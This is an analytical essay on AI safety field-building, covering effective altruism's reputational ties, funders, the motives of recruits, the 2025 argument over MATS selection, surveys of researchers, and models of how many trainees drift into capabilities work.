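In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported anger among staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed the new US AI Safety Institute. Employees had reportedly threatened to resign if Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, got a senior job there. They feared his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

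The story rested on two anonymous sources, as Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* pointed out, so it is hard to know how many people objected. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him in April and said she had chosen the best people in their fields. The Commerce Department's announcement listed his work at OpenAI, where he led the language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had also launched the evaluation project that became part of METR.

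The association therefore embarrassed Christiano, but he didn't lose the job over it, at least under President Biden. Renaming an organization could not have helped him, because the association was personal. Separation may protect recruits better than it protects the institutions that train them, since a student who enters the field today through a standalone group will have no record of EA conferences or forum posts for anyone to find in ten years.

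### Anthropic and the Trump administration

In October 2025 David Sacks, the Trump White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of using scare stories to get regulations that would suit it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company agreed with the administration on most AI policy. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that Anthropic was hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism while trying to bully the armed forces. Anthropic defended the two limits as narrow and said it would go to court.

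Nobody disputes that Anthropic refused, but Hegseth offered no evidence that EA was the reason, and many people who have never heard of EA object to autonomous weapons. Anthropic had also kept its distance from the label. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. But Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and used to run Open Philanthropy, had joined the staff, and several early investors and employees had come from the movement. Critics who want to connect an AI safety organization to EA can usually point to its employees or investors.

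Hostility to effective altruism (EA) comes from both parties. A former Biden official told Politico that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists "are the devil", while Silicon Valley considers them almost as left-wing as Elizabeth Warren. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) repeats the remark and adds that the public's view of AI safety is now very hard to separate from EA, which can only be true of the small part of the public that has a view of EA. There are signs that the rest could become less friendly. When Rethink described EA to Americans who had never heard of it, 57% liked the sound of it and 7% didn't, but approval had fallen slightly since 2024, most of all among Republicans.

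### One funder under several names

Many standalone groups depend on Coefficient Giving, usually indirectly through its grantee Kairos, which runs or funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, Pathfinder and SPAR. BlueDot, MATS and Constellation, where members may go next, are also Coefficient grantees.

The new names therefore offer no protection if the funder gets into trouble. Coefficient's money comes mainly from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, so it is not exposed to a run on deposits as FTX was. But if Coefficient had a scandal or lost interest in students, more than 100 Pathfinder organizers could lose their support at the same time. Money from other sources would help, and AI companies could easily afford to provide it, but a group that is supposed to ask whether those companies are behaving safely would then have a worse conflict of interest.

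Anyone who looks for the connection can find it. Kairos announced its grant from Coefficient, Coefficient's staff have publicly named their main grantees, and the organizers at Georgia Tech acknowledged Open Philanthropy's support when they wrote up their year. It is less clear what a first-year student hears at an introductory meeting. The student may not learn much from the funder's name anyway. In early 2025, only 4% of American adults claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name to Coefficient.

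### Two complaints about honesty

Some people accuse EA groups of using poverty as bait, because a student can come to a talk about effective charities and discover a few weeks later that the organizers mostly care about AI. An organizer of Georgia Tech's EA group worried that people would look up the movement after a talk, decide that it was really about existential risk, and feel duped. So the organizer named advanced AI and pandemics in the opening pitch, alongside global poverty and animal welfare, and students still signed up.

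A group can list four causes and still count it as a success only when members choose AI safety. Suppose a member thinks carefully for a year and decides to work on malaria. The organizers have run the group they advertised if they would be pleased with that decision. But if they would privately consider the year wasted, they should have told the member at the start that they were hoping for AI safety researchers. A standalone AI safety group avoids this problem because its members know its focus when they join.

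Critics complain that AI safety groups leave out the philosophy of their founders and funders. The groups' best reply is that nobody needs to disclose a premise their argument doesn't use. A Quaker who campaigns against landmines can talk about how many children they injure, and listeners can check the figures without knowing anything about Quaker beliefs. Learning later that the campaigner is a Quaker gives them no reason to change their minds about landmines. The case for AI safety based on people alive today works the same way. The organizers aren't hiding catastrophic risk either, since they voted overwhelmingly to mention it in their advertising.

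The reply is convincing for a first pitch, but less so once a group starts giving career advice. An adviser who counts future people may recommend a job that makes sense only if the student counts them too. Similarly, a mentor may steer a student who wants to stop chatbots from harming teenagers towards work on loss of control, because extinction would be so much worse. The mentor may be right even if only the living count. But if the advice depends on counting future generations, the argument does rely on that premise, and the mentor should tell the student so.

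A student deciding how far to trust a reading list has reason to want to know who paid for it, even if every argument on the list is valid, because a sponsor can influence which questions researchers ask and which answers get published. For the same reason, medical journals ask who paid for a drug trial even when the data look sound.

Disclosing ties to EA would probably do recruiters little harm, since few people dislike the sound of EA when someone describes it to them. Concealing those ties could do much more. The researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in Transformer, argued that outsiders find it hard to trust AI safety's stated motives when those motives lead to the same behaviour as seeking power. If a fellow tells a congressional office on the first day who pays their salary and what the funder believes, a reporter has much less to expose. A student group could disclose the same information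 in two sentences on its website.

### Protecting effective altruism from AI safety

AI safety can also damage effective altruism's reputation. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the Discord server of PauseAI, an activist group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. A charity that hands out mosquito nets has nothing to do with any of this, and can say so more easily if it doesn't share a name and a conference with people who campaign about AI.

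A commenter on Barnes's post about separating the two communities had met people at EA conferences who work on global health, and summed up their mood as "we're not sure this place is really for us anymore". They have many other organizations to go to, so they may well leave if AI comes to dominate EA. The Centre for Effective Altruism's head of communications wanted to go further and let effective giving grow as a separate movement, "without all the baggage of EA".

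The collapse of FTX may have made it harder to separate AI safety's reputation from EA's. In the December 2022 survey, people who gave high priority to poverty and mental health were more worried about the movement after the collapse, and more inclined to avoid being publicly linked to it, than people who gave high priority to AI and other existential risks. A commenter on the results predicted that, without reform, EA would become smaller, more committed and more longtermist. If people who care about poverty are the most likely to leave, those who remain will be increasingly hard to tell apart from the AI safety community, even if the two groups use separate names.

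## What motivates recruits and whether it matters

Recruits often have different reasons for doing the same work. These differences show mainly when the work becomes dull or less obviously useful, when another company offers twice the salary, or when a researcher's own employer starts taking risks with safety.

### What each motive predicts

Most people have several motives, and few could say how much each one contributes. The table lists the behaviour that each motive would probably produce on its own. These are guesses based on how the motives work, not findings.

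| Main motive | Stays in dull but useful work | Refuses a better-paid job outside safety | Leaves an employer over safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Not for long | Only if the new problems are less interesting | Rarely |
| Career and pay | While it helps their prospects | Rarely | If staying would damage their reputation |
| Fear for oneself and family | For a while | Hard to predict | If they think the employer is adding to the danger |
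| Concern for people alive | Yes | Usually | If they could do more good elsewhere |
| Concern for future generations | Yes | Usually | If they could do more good elsewhere |

A physicist motivated by curiosity may happily spend years working out what goes on inside a neural network, but will be harder to keep maintaining the software that runs other people's experiments. The big AI companies can also usually offer more interesting models to study.

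The effect of fear is harder to predict. A frightened engineer who realizes how little a safety career improves their own chance of survival might reasonably take a better-paid job and spend more time with their children. One of Kuhan Jeyapragasan's doubts about AI safety groups was that recruits without much altruism would notice that self-interest doesn't justify the work, and leave.

Altruists won't always resign over safety either. Someone who believes they can do more good inside a company will stay, and may look exactly like a colleague who stays for the salary. In a careers survey of MATS fellows, the three most popular employers were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The fellows may have thought those companies' safety teams do the most important work, or may have wanted to work somewhere famous that pays well.

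The last two rows of the table are the same. However, as MacAskill pointed out, people who care only about the living may take more risk to get AI's benefits sooner, so a longtermist might resign over a rushed launch that such a colleague would accept. In most other situations the two should behave alike. A recruiter who appeals to concern for everyone alive instead of concern for future generations therefore probably loses little of recruits' commitment. Appealing to curiosity or career prospects instead could lose a lot more.

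### How pay and prestige change who applies

When most academics considered AI safety a fringe subject, a promising student who joined the field could lose income and respect. Few people would accept that unless they cared about the problem. As salaries and prestige rise, the job attracts people who would like any well-paid job with clever colleagues. One EA Forum commenter suspected that some newcomers want status or future power, perhaps without realizing it. The commenter thought years spent in EA before moving to AI safety were decent evidence of motives other than these.

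An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 10,000 technically able students hear about a fellowship, and 500 of them (5%) are strongly committed, meaning that they would stay in safety work for half of what they could earn elsewhere. The fellowship pays badly and few people have heard of it. Of the committed students, 40% apply, compared with 1% of the others. Bayes' theorem gives the share of applicants who are committed:

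(0.40 × 0.05) ÷ (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 68%

A few years later the fellowship pays well and its alumni have jobs at famous companies. Now 60% of the committed students apply, since some of them couldn't afford to before, and so do 20% of the others:

(0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

Committed applicants have increased from 200 to 300, but other applicants have increased from 95 to 1,900. A committed student used to be 40 times as likely to apply as anyone else and is now only three times as likely, so an application is much weaker evidence of commitment than it was.

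Suppose also that one in ten applicants in each group is exceptionally able and the fellowship fills its 100 places by ability alone. The last column adds a test of commitment that 80% of committed applicants and 20% of the others pass.

| | Badly paid | Well paid | Well paid, with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed applicants considered | 200 | 300 | 240 |
| Other applicants considered | 95 | 1,900 | 380 |
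| Exceptional people admitted | 30 | 100 | 62 |
| Committed people admitted | 68 | 14 | 39 |
| Admitted who are both | 20 | 14 | 24 |

Without a test of commitment, the well-paid fellowship admits a much abler class than the badly paid one but fewer people who are both exceptional and committed, even though more such people apply. With a fairly good test, it admits more of them than the badly paid fellowship does. That advantage disappears if applicants learn what to say. If 60% of the uncommitted applicants pass, the number of exceptional and committed people admitted falls to 17.

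Low pay is a crude way to test commitment, since it also selects for people with rich parents. But if it matters why people apply, a fellowship that raises its pay needs another way to find out.

*How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) says that MATS designed its outreach and selection to attract people motivated by reducing global catastrophic risk from AI. At the time, it relied mainly on word of mouth and on advertising where such people already gathered, such as AI safety Slack workspaces, specialist job boards, LessWrong and the EA Forum. MATS wanted to reach more people outside its network, but had no plans to relax its preference for applicants motivated by existential risk.

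### The argument over MATS

In November 2025, people close to MATS argued publicly about whether that preference had survived. The argument began in the comments on a post by Ryan Kidd, the programme's director, about the field's need for more founders. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, wrote that the typical MATS participant had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. He claimed that about half of participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the programme.

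Kidd said this didn't match his experience. Mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved, he said, and MATS had gone from accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Habryka answered that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were applying for the wrong reasons. He suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted machine-learning skill and little else. None of Kidd's figures measured whether fellows understood the risk or cared about it, so he and Habryka could both have been right.

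Simon Lermen, who had taken part in the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts, then wrote in his own post that Habryka's claim was sadly somewhat true. Some people he talked to in the later cohort seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, and in both cohorts he considered those who took it most seriously to be exceptions. But he also thought that most participants were very concerned about it, and when someone asked whether "most" meant 55% or 80%, he said it was probably closer to 55%. He also cited a poll in which a significant minority of fellows said they had pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book about the danger. Pre-orders are a rough measure of concern at best, since many worried people don't pre-order books.

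Lermen wanted MATS to state plainly on its website that AI could kill everyone, which might deter people who mainly wanted a line on their CV. He also proposed a short test, taken without the internet or a language model, with questions such as why training might give a system a drive to seek power. He thought that someone who understood the problem but had no technical skill was worth more to the field than a skilled person who didn't understand it.

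A commenter disagreed strongly with that last point, writing that most senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out. Experiments have also become harder to run as models have become more complicated, the commenter argued, so the field mainly needs people who can do the technical work. Some work that reduces existential risk doesn't require believing in it. For example, a programmer who isn't worried about extinction can still help alignment researchers by building good tools.

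Someone objected that a person who doesn't care about the risk will just take the highest-paying job, which won't be building tools for alignment research. The defender of technical skill replied that people who aren't worried about extinction aren't necessarily greedy, and may take pride in their work or find it interesting. That is true, but as the objector pointed out, a person can satisfy both motives more easily by helping build more powerful AI. The objector also noted that MATS trains people early in their careers and can't control what they do next, so its best way to influence them is to select for and encourage the right motivation.

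The strongest argument in the thread seems to be that a recruit's beliefs may matter much more in a fellowship than in a job building a tool. An organization that needs software can hire an indifferent programmer, tell them what to build and keep the result. A fellowship pays for a few months of work, but most of its value comes from what the fellow does over the following decades, which their beliefs may strongly influence.

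The commenter who defended technical skill came to agree with part of this. They said mentors should have a large say in whom they take, but mostly want to finish the current project, so MATS might need to give more weight to the long term. The commenter thought MATS could do this without giving up much skill because it gets a hundred times as many applicants as it can accept. The actual ratio for summer 2026 was about 17 to one, which still leaves room to choose but means MATS would have to give up more skill than the commenter assumed.

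Lermen's test might not have helped much anyway. The same commenter thought applicants could easily learn the answers, and people can know an argument without being moved by it. In a separate discussion about hiring, someone said they understood their employer's product, why it existed and everyone involved with it, but were still ready to leave for a better job. The ranking of AI risks on MATS's application form presumably has the same weakness. Understanding may still affect behaviour indirectly. One participant in the thread argued that people who really understand why AI might go badly would be much less likely to help OpenAI make it more powerful.

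The two sides also disagreed about what kind of researcher the field needs. Kidd was glad that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. He didn't mind if mentors chose people mainly for their ability to carry out research. But he thought mentors might value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over routine experiments.

A MATS mentor rejected both tests. He preferred people who badly want to understand how intelligence works to people who care about existential risk, although he thought caring about the risk was sometimes a good sign of wanting to understand. Most of the projects at the latest poster session had struck him as shallow, and he had started choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without producing much that an employer could see. That takes unusual curiosity, because a finished project does more for a fellow's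 career. Habryka then softened his position, saying he would want a new colleague at Lightcone to believe in its mission but felt much less strongly about requiring the same of everyone in the field.

Even if the typical fellow did become less worried about extinction, higher pay and prestige may not be the main reason. One commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, most of whom had since been through the programme. Another guessed that the early cohorts were worse on average but more varied, and so produced more of the very best people. Lermen recalled a few extremely impressive people in the fourth cohort, and also more who were very incompetent, which fits this guess.

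### Evidence about people already in the field

In 2023, Jeyapragasan argued for putting more effort into AI safety groups. He wrote that a large portion of the people working full time on existential risk from AI, and perhaps most of them, were not mainly motivated by impartial, future-focused altruism. He called this anecdotal, and it also supported his case, since it suggested that recruiters could do without the philosophy. David Manheim had a similar impression, but the two know the same field and could easily share a mistake about it.

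A commenter asked Jeyapragasan what could motivate these recruits besides altruism or selfish fear for themselves or their families. Curiosity and ambition are other possible motives, and a person can also want to protect everyone alive today without giving equal weight to people born in 2300. Jeyapragasan's impression was that the students most involved in AI safety groups seemed to be asking how they could reduce existential risk the most, rather than which part of the problem was most stimulating. He had low confidence in this impression, which covered only the keenest members.

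In a 2025 discussion of whether AI safety still needs EA, someone complained that the movement had become a supplier of talent to Anthropic. A commenter who shared some of that annoyance replied that people from EA were still doing far more than their share of the scrappy, unglamorous work. The commenter guessed that EAs usually make up under 25% of the trust and safety teams at frontier companies, which deal with misuse of the companies' products, but had made up over 80% of the staff on the least glamorous AI safety projects the commenter had worked on.

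Those figures come from one person's experience. If they held generally, they would be good evidence that EA recruits accept worse conditions for the sake of the work, but hiring patterns could also explain them. Small projects often hire friends of friends, so a project that EAs funded and ran would have mostly EA staff whatever their motives. A large company recruits from the whole technology industry, so its teams would have a lower share of EAs even if EAs were no more devoted than anyone else.

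A different commenter in that discussion claimed that the vast majority of people doing top-tier AI safety work have roughly EA values, whether or not they call themselves EAs, but admitted to knowing a lot of EAs. Someone replied that this depends on what counts as top-tier. The reply said that if it means preventing extinction, many of the people doing it will be EAs, because EA has spent years sending people into that work. EAs would be far less common among researchers who study cultural bias in AI or its effect on jobs.

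The largest attempt to measure the values of alignment researchers directly seems to be a pair of surveys by AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported on about 125 alignment researchers, and a companion survey covered about 250 people in EA who didn't work on technical alignment. Both groups answered standard questions about personality and moral values.

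| | Alignment researchers | Others in EA |
|---|---|---|
| Value placed on compassion | Lower | Higher |
| Value placed on liberty | Leaned towards it | Leaned away from it |
| Value placed on tradition | Low | Low |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |

The lower score for compassion loosely fits Jeyapragasan's impression. But a questionnaire about moral values doesn't show why someone took a job, and a person can score low on compassion and still be determined to prevent extinction. About two-thirds of the researchers seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. According to Berg, the best predictor of their views on this was how much they valued liberty, so differences in values may affect what outcomes people in the field want even when they do similar work.

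The sample may also be unrepresentative. AE Studio recruited mainly by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible response. Williams, a respondent, heard about the survey through the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, and took part largely to get it the donation. Williams was unsure of having enough experience to count as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp was the most popular choice for the donations. Berg replied that the programme's public appeal for funds might explain this. That is plausible, but many of the 125 respondents could still have been beginners.

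The EA survey suggests that EA membership is not proof of concern for future generations. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that EA respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. A critic pointed out that people may call a cause "promising" because it is less developed, not because they think it deserves priority. AE Studio replied that it relied mainly on two more direct statements, about whether EA's shift towards longtermism was good and whether longtermist causes should be EA's main focus. Respondents were slightly negative about the shift. However, the survey sampled EA members outside technical alignment, and those who had moved into it might have answered differently.

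More recent surveys of AI researchers in general cover their opinions rather than their motives. In one, 78% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. In another survey, only 3% of AI researchers mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. A fellowship that recruits widely from machine learning will therefore reach many people who accept in principle that catastrophic risks matter but have never studied the argument or made those risks their priority.

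A better survey would ask people what they would give up. One LessWrong commenter suggested asking Anthropic's engineers, anonymously, how likely they would be to stop building language models for two years if the chief executive asked them to and kept paying their salaries. They would then answer again assuming AGI was one to three years away. People who work mainly for the money should find a paid pause easy to accept, while those who love the work might not. The survey would also have to ask about stopping without pay to find out who would make a financial sacrifice.

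## Movement of recruits into capabilities work

AI safety programmes teach skills that AI companies want, and some recruits end up using them to make AI more powerful. This movement into capabilities work is known as drift. If a recruit helps build a more dangerous model, the field may be worse off than if nobody had recruited them, whereas it loses only the training when a recruit leaves for an unrelated career.

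### How recruits get there

Some people train for safety work and can't find a job in it. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS estimated that the field was growing by about 25% a year and applications to MATS by 40–70%. If applications grew by 50% a year, they would more than triple in three years, while the field would nearly double. He said many people who do a moderate amount of retraining still don't get hired, because safety organizations mostly want people who can soon manage others.

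Someone Google turns down can usually try another large technology company. AI safety has few such alternatives, because the field has only 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, as Kidd estimated on the EA Forum. He thought the best option for many rejected applicants was a computer science doctorate or work at ordinary technology companies, many of which now build AI. He admitted that these options could be deeply unsatisfying for people who think AGI is near.

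Pay attracts people to the big AI companies, though not necessarily to their capabilities teams. Kidd said the frontier companies pay safety researchers the same rates as their colleagues, and guessed that a junior engineer would start on about $350,000. Among non-profits, he thought METR offered more than $300,000 for most roles and FAR AI paid its research scientists between $100,000 and $170,000. An engineer who wants more money can therefore leave a non-profit for a company's safety team and still do safety work. A later move to capabilities work may not raise their pay.

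Companies can also change what their staff work on, and people disagree about how often this happens. In an online debate about OpenAI, one participant said that people who went there to research catastrophic risks had basically not ended up in capabilities or product roles against their will. Elsewhere, someone cited Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the company strongly favours safety work that also improves capabilities. Both could be true, since a company can steer a team towards commercially useful work by choosing which of its proposals to approve, without transferring anyone.

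Even safety research that goes as planned can improve products. Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make models do what people want. It also helped turn programs that continued a piece of text into assistants that follow instructions, which made them far more useful. Kidd compared it to steering on a plane, saying that once people saw the plane would land where they wanted, they wanted a faster engine. He was undecided about whether the technique had sped up capabilities unnecessarily. He thought that somebody else would probably have developed it soon, and that the safety field was then too small to have done much with an extra year or two.

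Kidd considers the field's main strategy to be getting AI systems to do much of the alignment research. This plan faces the same difficulty, because a system that can run alignment experiments can probably also run experiments on making AI more powerful. Kidd's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, found this "uncomfortably close" to AI improving itself.

### Counting them

An engineer at Anthropic might spend three days a week testing whether a model deceives its users and two days on pretraining, in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. If a survey asks the engineer to choose between alignment and capabilities, they will probably choose alignment. A colleague who spends two days on testing and three on pretraining might choose it too, because most people who joined a company to work on safety would like to think they still do.

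MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (limiting the damage an AI system can do even if it misbehaves), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 56 people. One respondent (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. MATS later added an erratum naming three alumni who worked on capabilities.

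The response rate implies that about 85 alumni did not answer, and any who had moved to capabilities work may have been reluctant to tell a safety programme. If half of the 85 had gone into safety and a fifth into capabilities, the true ratio of safety to capabilities would have been between 5 and 6 to 1, instead of the 56 to 1 among those who replied. The survey is also old, and most of the 446 alumni MATS had by the start of 2026 finished too late to be in it.

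Newer figures give more information about who stayed in safety than about who left. One MATS announcement limits the 80% figure for alumni in safety work to those who finished before 2025, but MATS has also given it without that restriction, and Kidd applied it to all 446 alumni in his interview. He said it included independent researchers living on grants. After its spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that 61% of the fellows were working on AI safety full time within five months and that another 22% were doing "some safety related work", a vague category.

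MATS's 2025 alumni survey doesn't settle the matter either. Its published breakdown covers 106 people, and adding its cohorts together gives about 95% at AI safety organizations and 81% at frontier labs. Unless the table contains a mistake, many people must be counted in both categories, and someone who trains models at Anthropic could presumably be one of them. The written summary beside the table gives a lower range for safety organizations.

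In a 2026 comment on Asya Bergal's case for capacity-building, a MATS staff member wrote that the programme's long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The staff member gave no headcount and didn't define either kind of role. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio puts 10% in capabilities, about seven times the share in the 2024 survey. Movement into capabilities work may have increased as more alumni joined AI companies and had time to change jobs, or the 2024 survey may have missed much of it.

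### The break-even ratio

Whether 8 to 1 is good enough depends on how much good and harm the recruits do. Let v be the benefit from each recruit who works on safety and h the harm from each who works on capabilities, measured in the same units. If S recruits go into safety and C into capabilities, the programme's net effect is Sv − Ch. It does more good than harm when

S ÷ C > h ÷ v

With eight recruits in safety for every one in capabilities, MATS does more good than harm as long as a capabilities recruit does less than eight times as much harm as a safety recruit does good. People who do neither kind of work don't affect this result, but their training still costs money.

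Fieldbuilders have proposed values that would make this very easy to pass. Kidd wrote in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. His reasons were that safety has more easy problems left to solve and that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". The MATS staff member who reported the 8 to 1 ratio thought one safety researcher could make up for about 100 capabilities researchers, but didn't think 10 was a crazy figure. The last two rows of the table are illustrations.

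| View | Capabilities recruits that one safety recruit offsets | Break-even ratio (S ÷ C) | Result at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS staff member, 2026 | 100 | 0.01 | Passes by 800 times |
| The same person's more cautious figure | 10 | 0.1 | Passes by 80 times |
| Kidd, 2023 | 5–10 | 0.1–0.2 | Passes by 40–80 times |
| Equal good and harm | 1 | 1 | Passes by 8 times |
| Ten times as much harm as good | 0.1 | 10 | Fails |

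These proposals come from people at MATS, who naturally think well of their fellows' research. They also compare safety recruits with the typical capabilities researcher, but a MATS alumnus who moves into capabilities may be far from typical. MATS selects for research skill, and a frontier company won't hire many of its alumni for unimportant work such as making image generators. If one of these alumni advances dangerous capabilities as much as 50 typical researchers, the break-even ratio rises to between 5 and 10 on Kidd's figures, so MATS's ratio of 8 to 1 might or might not be enough. On the staff member's main figure, the break-even ratio rises only to 0.5, which MATS still easily exceeds.

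The formula also assumes that safety recruits do no harm, which is hard to square with Kidd's remark that all safety work is capabilities work. If each safety recruit also does a fraction k of the harm that a capabilities recruit does, the condition becomes

S ÷ C > h ÷ (v − kh)

When h is a tenth of v, the break-even ratio rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, even if safety recruits do as much for capabilities as capabilities recruits do (k = 1). But if kh is at least as large as v, safety recruits do at least as much harm as good, and no ratio is high enough. A commenter under Bergal's post took this possibility seriously. Work that makes today's models reliable may speed up the whole industry and still be useless for controlling systems much smarter than people. The commenter no longer believed that such work mostly backfires, but knew people who still did.

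### When a better ratio helps

Another commenter on the post defended programmes like MATS with a hypothetical example. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. The commenter called this much better, and thought it was very pessimistic to assume that half of all fellows would go into capabilities.

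By the break-even formula, though, adding 500 people to each side helps only if a safety researcher does more good than a capabilities researcher does harm. The improved ratio isn't evidence of that, because the field starts out so lopsided that almost any programme will improve the ratio, including one that sends 100 people into safety and 900 into capabilities.

In one simple model, what matters is the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers. Suppose dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a total of 100,000 years of work, and the outcome depends on how much safety work people finish before then.

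| Programme adds | Years until dangerous AI | Years of safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 500 to safety, 500 to capabilities | 9.5 | 14,286 |
| 100 to safety, 900 to capabilities | 9.2 | 10,092 |

In this model, adding people helps if their ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is higher than the existing field's, so the break-even ratio is 1 to 10. It would be 1 to 100 if capabilities researchers outnumbered safety researchers by a hundred to one. The claim that safety deserves more people because it is neglected rests on roughly this reasoning.

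The model counts time only for the research people can do in it. In the last row, the world gets less than 1% more safety work and loses ten months in which governments could have passed laws or agreed a treaty. Adding people also can't speed up some research, because each step depends on the one before. In comments on his 2023 post, Kidd accepted that careful research of this kind makes more sense if there is plenty of time, and that growing the field rapidly is a risk. MATS expected to have little time, so it tried to get as many people working in parallel as it prudently could.

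### MATS's precautions

Kidd's post responded to critics who said that AI safety programmes were growing the field too quickly, partly by training people who would go on to advance capabilities. His main defence was that most fellows would have worked in AI even without MATS. The typical fellow in 2023 was already a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% of fellows were undergraduates.

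MATS also deliberately made itself less attractive than a comparable industry programme. It paid more than a university would, but much less than its typical fellow could have earned as an intern at a company. Applicants had to answer hard questions about AI safety and know as much as someone who had taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. A month into the main phase, each fellow had to submit a plan naming the danger they were working on and explaining how their research would reduce it. Kidd thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five typical capabilities researchers, and believed that if it did, the other fellows would far outweigh them.

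If 10% of alumni now work in capabilities, even a cohort of 50 would have produced five people who do. Some of the precautions have also weakened. MATS has dropped its compulsory reading and now advertises far more widely than in 2023, and it has sponsored podcasts and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Kidd said in 2026 that MATS puts little weight on broad knowledge of AI safety when selecting applicants, mostly because mentors don't ask for it, and that this may be a weakness. MATS still scores how applicants think about AI risk, and its review of admissions (MATS) recommended keeping the score without trusting it blindly.

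The low stipend is still a financial barrier. In summer 2026 it was $15,000 for twelve weeks, equivalent to $65,000 a year, plus housing and meals. That should put off people who only want money now, but it is less likely to deter someone who sees twelve weeks of low pay as a way to get a $350,000 job later.

### What they would have done otherwise

If Kidd is right that most fellows would have gone into AI anyway, counting all the alumni who work on capabilities exaggerates the programme's harm, because some of them would have done that work without it. When a fellow who was heading for capabilities chooses safety instead, the programme has two benefits, since safety gains a researcher and capabilities loses one. The table shows how much this can matter for 100 fellows, of whom 80 end up in safety and 10 in capabilities. All the figures are invented except the 8 to 1 ratio.

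| Without the programme | Change in safety workers | Change in capabilities workers | When the programme helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 safety, 20 capabilities | +30 | −10 | Always |
| 40 safety, 10 capabilities | +40 | 0 | Always |
| 70 safety, 5 capabilities | +10 | +5 | If h is less than 2v |
| 78 safety, 2 capabilities | +2 | +8 | If h is less than a quarter of v |

An alumni survey would give the same results in all four cases. In the fourth, the fellows were already so keen on safety that MATS mainly gave a few of them the qualifications to work at a frontier company. This is a real possibility for a programme that selects committed, able people and introduces them to researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

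MATS mainly aims to speed up careers, and Kidd has argued that without it, many fellows would have moved to a research hub on a small grant and hoped that a mentor would answer their emails. Getting those people to useful work a year sooner could be very valuable. But a fellow who later moves to capabilities work brings the extra year of experience there, so acceleration raises both v and h.

Who else the employer could have hired matters for capabilities jobs too. If OpenAI would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the alumnus has done very little harm by taking the job, even if the job itself is harmful. Companies with enormous budgets and thousands of applicants can probably replace most people, but they may find it harder to replace the few whose ideas lead to a new way of training models.

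None of these calculations include the applicants MATS rejects. It turned down more than 2,000 for summer 2026, many of whom will have improved their machine-learning skills in order to apply. If doing so led just 1% of those rejected into capabilities jobs they would not otherwise have taken, that would add about 20 capabilities workers. At the usual rates, the 126 people who received offers would produce about 100 safety workers and 13 capabilities workers, a ratio of about 8 to 1. Including the additional 20 would lower the ratio to about 3 to 1. The fellowship could also get some credit if a few rejected applicants found safety jobs because of their preparation.

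### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

These calculations have so far mostly treated recruits as interchangeable. A commenter under Bergal's post argued that the largest effects came from a few founders. The commenter wrote that, loosely speaking, efforts to get people working on existential risk led to the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the commenter's view, anyone who counts those companies should probably conclude that capacity-building has done far more harm than good so far, but the commenter wasn't sure the companies should count.

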